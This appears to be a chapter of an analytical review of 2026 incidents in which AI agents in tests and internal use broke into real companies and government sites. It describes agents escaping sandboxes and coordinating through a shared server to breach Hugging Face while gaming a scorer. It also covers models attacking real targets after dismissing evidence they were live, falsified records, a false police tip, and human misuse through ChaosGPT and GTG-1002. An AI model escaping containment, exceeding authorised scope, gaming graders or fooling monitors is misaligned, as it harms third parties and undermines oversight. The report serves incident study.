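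But a model's written belief that it is in a simulation may not have caused its actions. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's later assessment contradicts its first explanation, and that the company examined whether the models' reasoning was biased. If a model tends to accept whichever reading of the evidence lets it continue, "this is only a simulation" may be an excuse that its training favours. An investigator could test this by adding stronger signs that the setting is real and seeing whether the model stops.

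Agents can sometimes work out a lot about where they are. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the staff's initial precautions. A model that suspects it is being tested might attack more freely because it thinks the targets are fake, or behave better because it expects to be graded. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra experiment. It could distort the comparison between models as well as the individual rates, since a newer model may be better at noticing a simulation.

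The idea that agents take unintended routes because they think they are being tested is a weaker explanation when they are doing ordinary work. METR thinks most of its 24 public cases happened in real use, and the agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job for a real company. That agent may have thought its command would affect only the staging copy, which is a different mistake from believing the whole setting was a test.

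## How did agents in tests enter real companies' systems?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. The developers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most each model could do, and relied on isolation to keep the attacks away from real targets. At OpenAI, the agents broke out of their sandboxes. At Anthropic, the test machines had an internet connection that nobody had noticed. These weaknesses explain how the agents reached outsiders' computers, but not why many of them carried on after noting that a target was real or out of bounds.

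### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, OpenAI gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Each agent works in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. But OpenAI's agents all fetched software from the same internal package server, and they found each other, and then a way out of their sandboxes, through that server.

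Agents had begun misusing the server in May, during training. OpenAI dates the first attempt to 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had got online. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

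On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control, so the responders took the server offline and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July on a fresh server.

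OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the message board or its significance, although responders had found it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

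### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July agents started a new message board on the replacement server. About 1,200 of them used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation.

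About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other abilities. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first public statement, OpenAI described the internal model as more capable than Sol and not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI calls the model a research prototype that it never intended to release.

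OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for help usually had a task they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

On 10 July an agent found credentials exposed on the public internet that belonged to users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents got into the company's own systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join them. About 700 eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process users' datasets, took credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from access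 to one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the infrastructure. They also used other people's accounts at two outside services to store material and relay requests.

A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It published a notice on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

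OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert because agents were attacking its own infrastructure. Responders investigating that alert found stored Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had detected, ended and publicly disclosed the attack without OpenAI's help.

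OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### What the agents were looking for

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's report, published the same day as OpenAI's, instead attributes the agents' behavior mainly to an attempt to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

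Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for getting the flags. They did not use it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag at once. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues about it.

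METR's evidence about motive comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model labelled every motive it found. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both interests, and these two explanations differ less than they seem to. Only 21 agents mentioned helping other agents. When the AI model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions for about 30.

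METR says only that the attack "seemed" to have this main motive, and it did not have time to check the labels in detail. The labelling model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the attackers. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove unpublished information from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. METR has better evidence for the scale of the event. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

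The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

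Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions, apparently to fool the scorer rather than to hide from people. METR found faked results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), all of them small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but whether tampering affected the logs matters because investigators depend on them to reconstruct what an agent did.

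### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents. Each test gave Claude a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

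In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account left out. The model recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason.

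Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it over about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that its internet access was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year 2026.

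An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. Researchers have since restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of these reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic now says that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome", so that run is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

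Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Other cases with Irregular, and a training run

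Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems during tests with Irregular, and Meta had a case with the same partner. A shared partner makes a common fault in the test set-up more likely, so the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases are not independent evidence about the three developers' models.

OpenAI's next case occurred during training. On 20 September, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. It had already cut back its research agents' internet access two months earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in.

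### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. It had also disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. It then set the agents a cybersecurity challenge. They had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the technical report quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm. That report lists five possible contributing factors, including the missing safeguards.

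AISI ran the test 122 times across several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI also saw "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected conduct this severe.

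The activity began on 25 July. Cyber Daily reports that staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and opened an investigation within an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

Ten runs out of 122 is a failure rate of 8% across several models, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in at most two runs, so Mythos 5 must account for eight or nine of the ten. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in about 14% of its runs if it had half of the total, and in at least 40% if it had only 20. Calculating how much more likely Mythos 5 was to misbehave requires the number of runs each model had, not just the 17-to-2 split in actions.

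Anthropic's July search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for AISI's agents was thousands of times higher, but the two rates are not directly comparable because AISI gave every agent an internet connection and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful entries among runs in which Claude might have been able to get online.

### The cases compared

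The times in this table run from an agent's first known action against an outside party, except in the OpenAI row. There, they run from 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems. Anthropic says only that the earliest of its three July cases date from April, so the table gives the longest possible delay for them.

| Case | Task | Instructions | What failed in containment | Affected parties | Time to detection; to public disclosure |
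|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Use a known flaw to retrieve a flag | Use only that flaw; other methods would fail | A shared server linked the agents to each other and to the internet | Hugging Face and users of two other services | 9 days; 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | A simulation with no internet; no limits on the search | The machines were online | A company with the same name as the target | Up to 114 days; up to 120 days |
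| Claude Mythos 5 | The same kind of task | The same | The same | 15 systems, including a security company's | Up to 114 days; up to 120 days |
| Anthropic's research model | The same kind of task | The same | The same | One company | Up to 114 days; up to 120 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same kind of task | No internet; no limits on the search | The same | Outside organisations | About 7 months; about 8 months |
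| AISI | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | No list of forbidden actions online | Nothing broke: AISI had allowed internet access | People and organisations targeted without success | 3 days; 10 days |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' part in the attack. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week earlier. Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for much longer. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic was not yet reviewing its transcripts closely enough to notice them.

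### Operator error or model conduct?

Proper isolation of the test environments would probably have prevented every break-in described here, and Anthropic says this about its own incidents. Operator error is therefore part of the cause of each break-in. To find out how much the model's behavior contributed, researchers can leave the connection to outside systems open, change what the model knows about its situation, and see whether it still attacks. Anthropic did this by restarting its models partway through the original runs with edited evidence about their situation.

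The results suggest that the model's own conduct was a major cause in the Mythos 5 case. The false statement in its instructions gave it a reason to believe it was in a simulation, but it kept that belief despite evidence to the contrary. Adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge correctly that the systems were real.

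The operator's instructions matter more for Opus 4.7. The model recognised that the company was real but treated it as a permitted target because the name matched and the machine could reach it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A sentence listing the permitted systems might have prevented the incident. The model was still reckless, since it almost never questioned whether the company was a permitted target before attacking.

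Reruns of the research model suggest that it behaved worse than the original transcript implied. It had spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and had concluded, against most of the evidence, that it was inside a complete replica. The Opus 4.6 case is harder to judge because Anthropic has not studied it as closely. That model could not abort the task, which points to a fault in the set-up, but this did not force it to attack anyone.

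These experiments led Anthropic to revise its first explanation, that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It now says its models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The revision deserves some weight because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

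The agents' own conduct is easiest to establish in the Hugging Face case. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, but they found their own way out, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But OpenAI, as the operator, also made serious mistakes. It set tasks that may have been impossible, gave a shared server to agents that should have been isolated, and let testing continue after the June alarm.

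OpenAI's training also contributed to the conduct. OpenAI found earlier cases in which training had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It nevertheless attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages from other agents. That explanation is hard to accept in full because in May an agent tried to break out over a spreadsheet, before there was any message board and without being told to hack anything.

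The way a test is set up can strongly affect how often agents behave this way. In July, OpenAI used simpler research instructions. When it gave its models the instructions and harness that customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level in preliminary tests.

In AISI's case, the open connection was deliberate, while the lack of written limits was an omission that applied to every agent. If the models otherwise worked under the same conditions, the set-up cannot explain why nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also did worst in Anthropic's own simulated replication, where it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their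 rate on real systems could be lower.

The July responses concentrated on isolation. The Mythos 5 case is a good reason to put isolation first, because a network block does not depend on whether anyone believes what the model writes. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incident. The monitor would have missed it because it also accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

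## How did agents reach government sites without permission?

In 2026, agents got into government sites without permission while looking up statistics or practising on web forms. Unlike the agents that entered companies' systems during hacking tests, they had not been asked to attack anything. No one has shown that they took personal data. Governments still objected, partly because they often learned of the access weeks or months later from the company behind the agent.

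### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, kept a separate website where researchers could look up aggregate figures. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

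The agent first tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it tried the Medicare statistics portal. It was denied some information there, but found a way in without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public material.

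After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began reviewing past agent runs and found the case. Its security team had recorded the access by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the access.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

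The announcement came 97 days after the access, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI wrote. Some of the remaining 14-day delay was deliberate. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity texted that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the case without mutual consent.

### What the Medicare agent reached, and who says so

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. In a public statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI also said the agent saw aggregate health statistics.

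Services Australia independently confirmed that the flaw existed. It is less clear that its assurance about patient records was independent of OpenAI's. The agency's brief to its minister on 18 September closely follows the wording of OpenAI's email, and that same day its staff were still checking the server's logs to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The brief also says there was no evidence that the agent had accessed or altered "data", among other things. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its agent had read files and created one.

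A better reason to believe that patients' records were safe is that the portal was separate from the system that runs Medicare. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said Medicare itself had "not been in any way compromised". He also called the agents' visits to three other health and crime-statistics sites "entirely normal", but the documents later showed that the agents had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

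"Medicare breach" is a misleading name for the case, because nobody has shown that the agent exposed any patient's details when it broke into the government server. Cyprus Mail put the case at the end of a list of Australian hacks that includes the theft of 9.7 million people's data from the insurer Medibank.

### OpenAI's agents on US sites

In late September 2026, The New York Times and The Washington Post reported on OpenAI agents that had misused US government websites. Some of the findings came from Transluce, an AI safety and security research company. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* and Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* summarise the two investigations and the replies from OpenAI and the agencies.

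| Site | Reported conduct | OpenAI's account | Government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department | An agent logged in with credentials it found exposed online | The agent should not have used them; the data were not sensitive | The data were public |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | Agents copied public information and shared it on an online forum | Some conduct was inappropriate, but there is no evidence that agents reached non-public data or exploited a flaw | Not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public data |
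| Education Department's civil rights office | Transluce says an agent tried to hack the site and failed | Still investigating | No evidence of any effect on the site or databases |
| City of Chicago | An agent obtained public information | OpenAI informed the city | No sign that it reached sensitive data |
| Navy, Justice Department, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Transluce found suspicious activity by agents | Transluce could not link it to OpenAI | None reported |

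The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, fits at most one of these cases, the login at the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports unauthorised access at both Commerce and the SEC. The SEC claim needs qualifying because, by OpenAI's account, the agents copied pages that anyone could read, though what they did with the information afterwards is a separate complaint.

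OpenAI said none of the incidents amounted to a breach, which is fair if "breach" means a loss of secret data. But an agent that logs in with credentials nobody gave it has got past an access control, even if the data behind it are public. OpenAI concedes that this agent should not have logged in that way.

The Education Department's reply doesn't contradict Transluce, since a failed attempt could leave the site and its databases unchanged. Settling that case would require the agent's own record or detailed logs of requests to the site.

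More cases may emerge. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*, OpenAI expects its review to take months and has notified dozens of third parties whose security controls its agents may have bypassed or whose services they affected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had disclosed the incidents more slowly than it would have liked because it had so many logs to analyse.

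### Georgia's voter totals

*Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) first reported the incident on 25 October 2026, nine days before the US midterm elections. State officials described it quite differently the next day.

Both sides agree that Claude collected aggregate counts, did not enter the voter registration system and changed no voting records, but they dispute how it got the counts. According to Anthropic, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*, Claude was working on an internal statistics project that needed public data. It learned from an archived copy of the state's website that a public dashboard issued access tokens to visitors. Without being told to, it requested a token and used it to query the dashboard for information "normally available for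 ...".

Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, rejected any suggestion of a hack. His office said on 26 October that Anthropic had confirmed that Claude bypassed no paywall and that the information was available through the state's free Data Hub (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data*, 2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic also told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the counts can be derived from voter data that the state sells to anyone. If the fee applies to that data and the dashboard is free, Claude got totals for free that another researcher might have calculated from a purchased file. "Paywall" would then be the wrong term, although Anthropic's own wording suggested it.

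Georgia's officials had a reason to play the case down before an election. Anthropic's first account deserves some weight because it was the less flattering one for the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had listed "working around a restriction" to reach data behind a token or a fee among Claude's unintended actions. It named no organisations, but one of its cases closely resembles Georgia's. In that case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's database with a token that the agency's dashboard gives to every visitor.

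Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026) points out that public data can still have conditions on how people retrieve it. Georgia may have meant the token only for visitors using the dashboard's own page, but neither side has published terms that would show whether it did.

Several reports made claims that the facts don't support. Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026) attributed the paywall claim to both Anthropic and Georgia's officials, although those officials deny it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI bot tied to Anthropic reaches public Georgia data hub* says state officials discovered the activity, but according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, Anthropic had told them about it some three weeks before the story broke. The story broke in the last days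 of the campaign, so the access happened more than about three weeks earlier, on a date the state has not released.

Anthropic's own statements also leave unclear what Claude was doing when it accessed the data. CNA's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* quotes a spokesperson who placed the access "in a training run", not a statistics project. The difference matters to an investigator because a training run might have rewarded Claude for getting the numbers by any method that worked.

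### A false murder tip and a real form

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank.

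Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. They did not prohibit submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* says Claude was told to stop before the final step, but that appears to merge two tests. According to Search Engine Journal, that instruction was part of a separate evaluation, in which Haiku 4.5 submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page.

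According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached their Real-Time Crime Center for review. The police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems but called the delay "unacceptable".

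Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view. The task makes this plausible. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to persistence, but nothing was obstructing Claude here. Claude did roughly what its instructions described, on a live police website that nobody had excluded, so most of the fault lies with the design of the test.

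In the second case, an unreleased Anthropic research model was also meant to practice, using a copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not identify the government website, and no agency has publicly given its own account.

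The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form and that the department processed none of them. UA.News repeated the report. The incident could be the same case as the practice form, but no published evidence connects them.

Anthropic has since extended a block on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. In the practice form case, this works better than a clearer instruction, because a model that loses its practice copy cannot reach the real form.

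### Why minor access matters to a state

Anthropic describes its cases as having "minimal real-world impact", and Marles called the Medicare incident relatively minor. Both are right about the technical damage, but a state also has other things to protect, such as public trust in its elections and records, and an agent can harm these without stealing anything.

Election officials need the losing side to accept the result. Aggregate counts cannot change a vote, but anyone who wants to reject the outcome can cite a headline about an AI taking voter data. Georgia issued its denial a day after the first story, and people who saw only that story may still believe that Claude broke into something.

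Tip lines have a different weakness. They accept anonymous messages because real witnesses may be afraid, and Claude's tip, with its blank name field, looked like one of these messages. If a detective needs two hours to check a tip, a hundred invented tips would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and an agent can write them quickly. Police could demand proof of identity, but that would also deter frightened witnesses. A spam filter stopped the tip in Philadelphia, but officials have not explained why, so they can't be sure it would stop another one.

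It is hard to prove that no intruder saw health data. Australia's government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation over a portal it described as non-sensitive, and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Patients cannot check whether an intruder saw their records, so they depend on the government's account, which in this case relied partly on OpenAI's.

### A foreign service or a confused agent?

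If Services Australia had noticed the intrusion in June, its staff would have seen an unknown party fail to get data from one health agency, break into another's server before dawn, list its files and test whether it could write new ones. They could have learned little from those traces about who was responsible, because a foreign intelligence service exploring a target might leave the same ones as an agent looking for statistics.

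An intruder's behaviour after getting in is a better clue, but not a decisive one. A spy would often take credentials or arrange a way back in, and OpenAI says its agent did neither. But a spy who found nothing of interest might also leave without doing either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did take credentials, though they were not spying for anyone, so aggressive behaviour doesn't rule out a confused agent.

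The best evidence of an agent's purpose is its task and the record of its run, and the company holds both. Services Australia already had OpenAI's explanation when it rated the incident as low in impact. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI for more context the day after it was informed. If they had not received the email, officials would have had to judge the same server logs without knowing the agent's task.

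The delay mattered even though no patient data are known to have leaked, because Australia could have misjudged the intrusion until OpenAI wrote. It could have blamed a foreign government for an accident, with diplomatic consequences that a later correction might not undo. Once such accidents became familiar, it could also have dismissed real espionage as another accident. A hostile intelligence service could encourage that second mistake by using an ordinary commercial agent and making the intrusion look unintended.

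Prompt notice from companies reduces the first risk more than the second. Honest companies can explain the intrusions they find in their own logs, but their silence does not prove that an intruder was hostile, because they may not have found the intrusion yet. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare case. The activity that Transluce noticed around the Navy and Justice Department sites is still unexplained. It looked like the work of agents, but Transluce could not establish whose they were.

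## What happens when people give agents harmful goals?

When someone gives an agent a harmful goal, the agent's failures protect other people. The danger comes from the task itself, unlike in the tests where agents went beyond their tasks and broke into companies. The first well-known attempt, in 2023, achieved nothing. By 2026, one person could use agents to break into more than a dozen organisations, though people still chose the targets and checked the results.

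### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023 an anonymous YouTube user posted a video of ChaosGPT, an agent whose five goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Quint reported that the user had switched on "continuous mode", which came with a warning that the agent might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

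ChaosGPT searched the web for destructive weapons and saved notes on nuclear ones. It then tried to recruit a second agent, which replied that it stood for peace. ChaosGPT told that agent to ignore its programming, but this failed, and ChaosGPT returned to searching. According to Futurism, its only result was a combative Twitter account.

Nobody had to intervene, because ChaosGPT could read public web pages, keep notes and post messages, but none of these gave it a weapon. The second agent's refusal was a weaker barrier than this lack of means. Both agents reportedly ran on GPT-3.5, so the same model pursued the goal under one set of instructions and rejected it under another.

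The video had more than 119,000 views within a week, according to Know Your Meme, and commentators treated it both as a joke and as a warning. IFLScience opened its article with "We regret to inform you", and The Decoder remarked that anyone still reading could assume the agent had not succeeded yet. The Quint called the video a "chilling demonstration" of AI's dangers. Joking was fair given what the agent had achieved, but the warning applied better to people, since somebody had given an agent this goal almost as soon as the software allowed it.

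### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. It named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

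The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude then did most of the work of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data, while the operators approved the major steps. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

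That percentage appears to leave out the work of building the attack software around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this work and that it was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation.

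Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check every claimed result. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that this checking limited the campaign's effectiveness. In the same testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. If that is right, the attackers kept most of their advantage despite the false findings.

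Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but Anthropic has not said how many failed because of Claude's mistakes. Some targets may have had good defences. Anthropic also cut the campaign short, detecting it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banning accounts over the following ten days.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that let other organisations look for the same attacker. He also said existing security tools could detect the techniques described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. That helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic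 claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had made things up and how often people had stepped in. Her questions are the most useful of the criticisms because the answers would show how much the agent's unreliability had hindered the attackers.

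Others doubted the motives of the people involved. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun also had a stake in the dispute. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution to China "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

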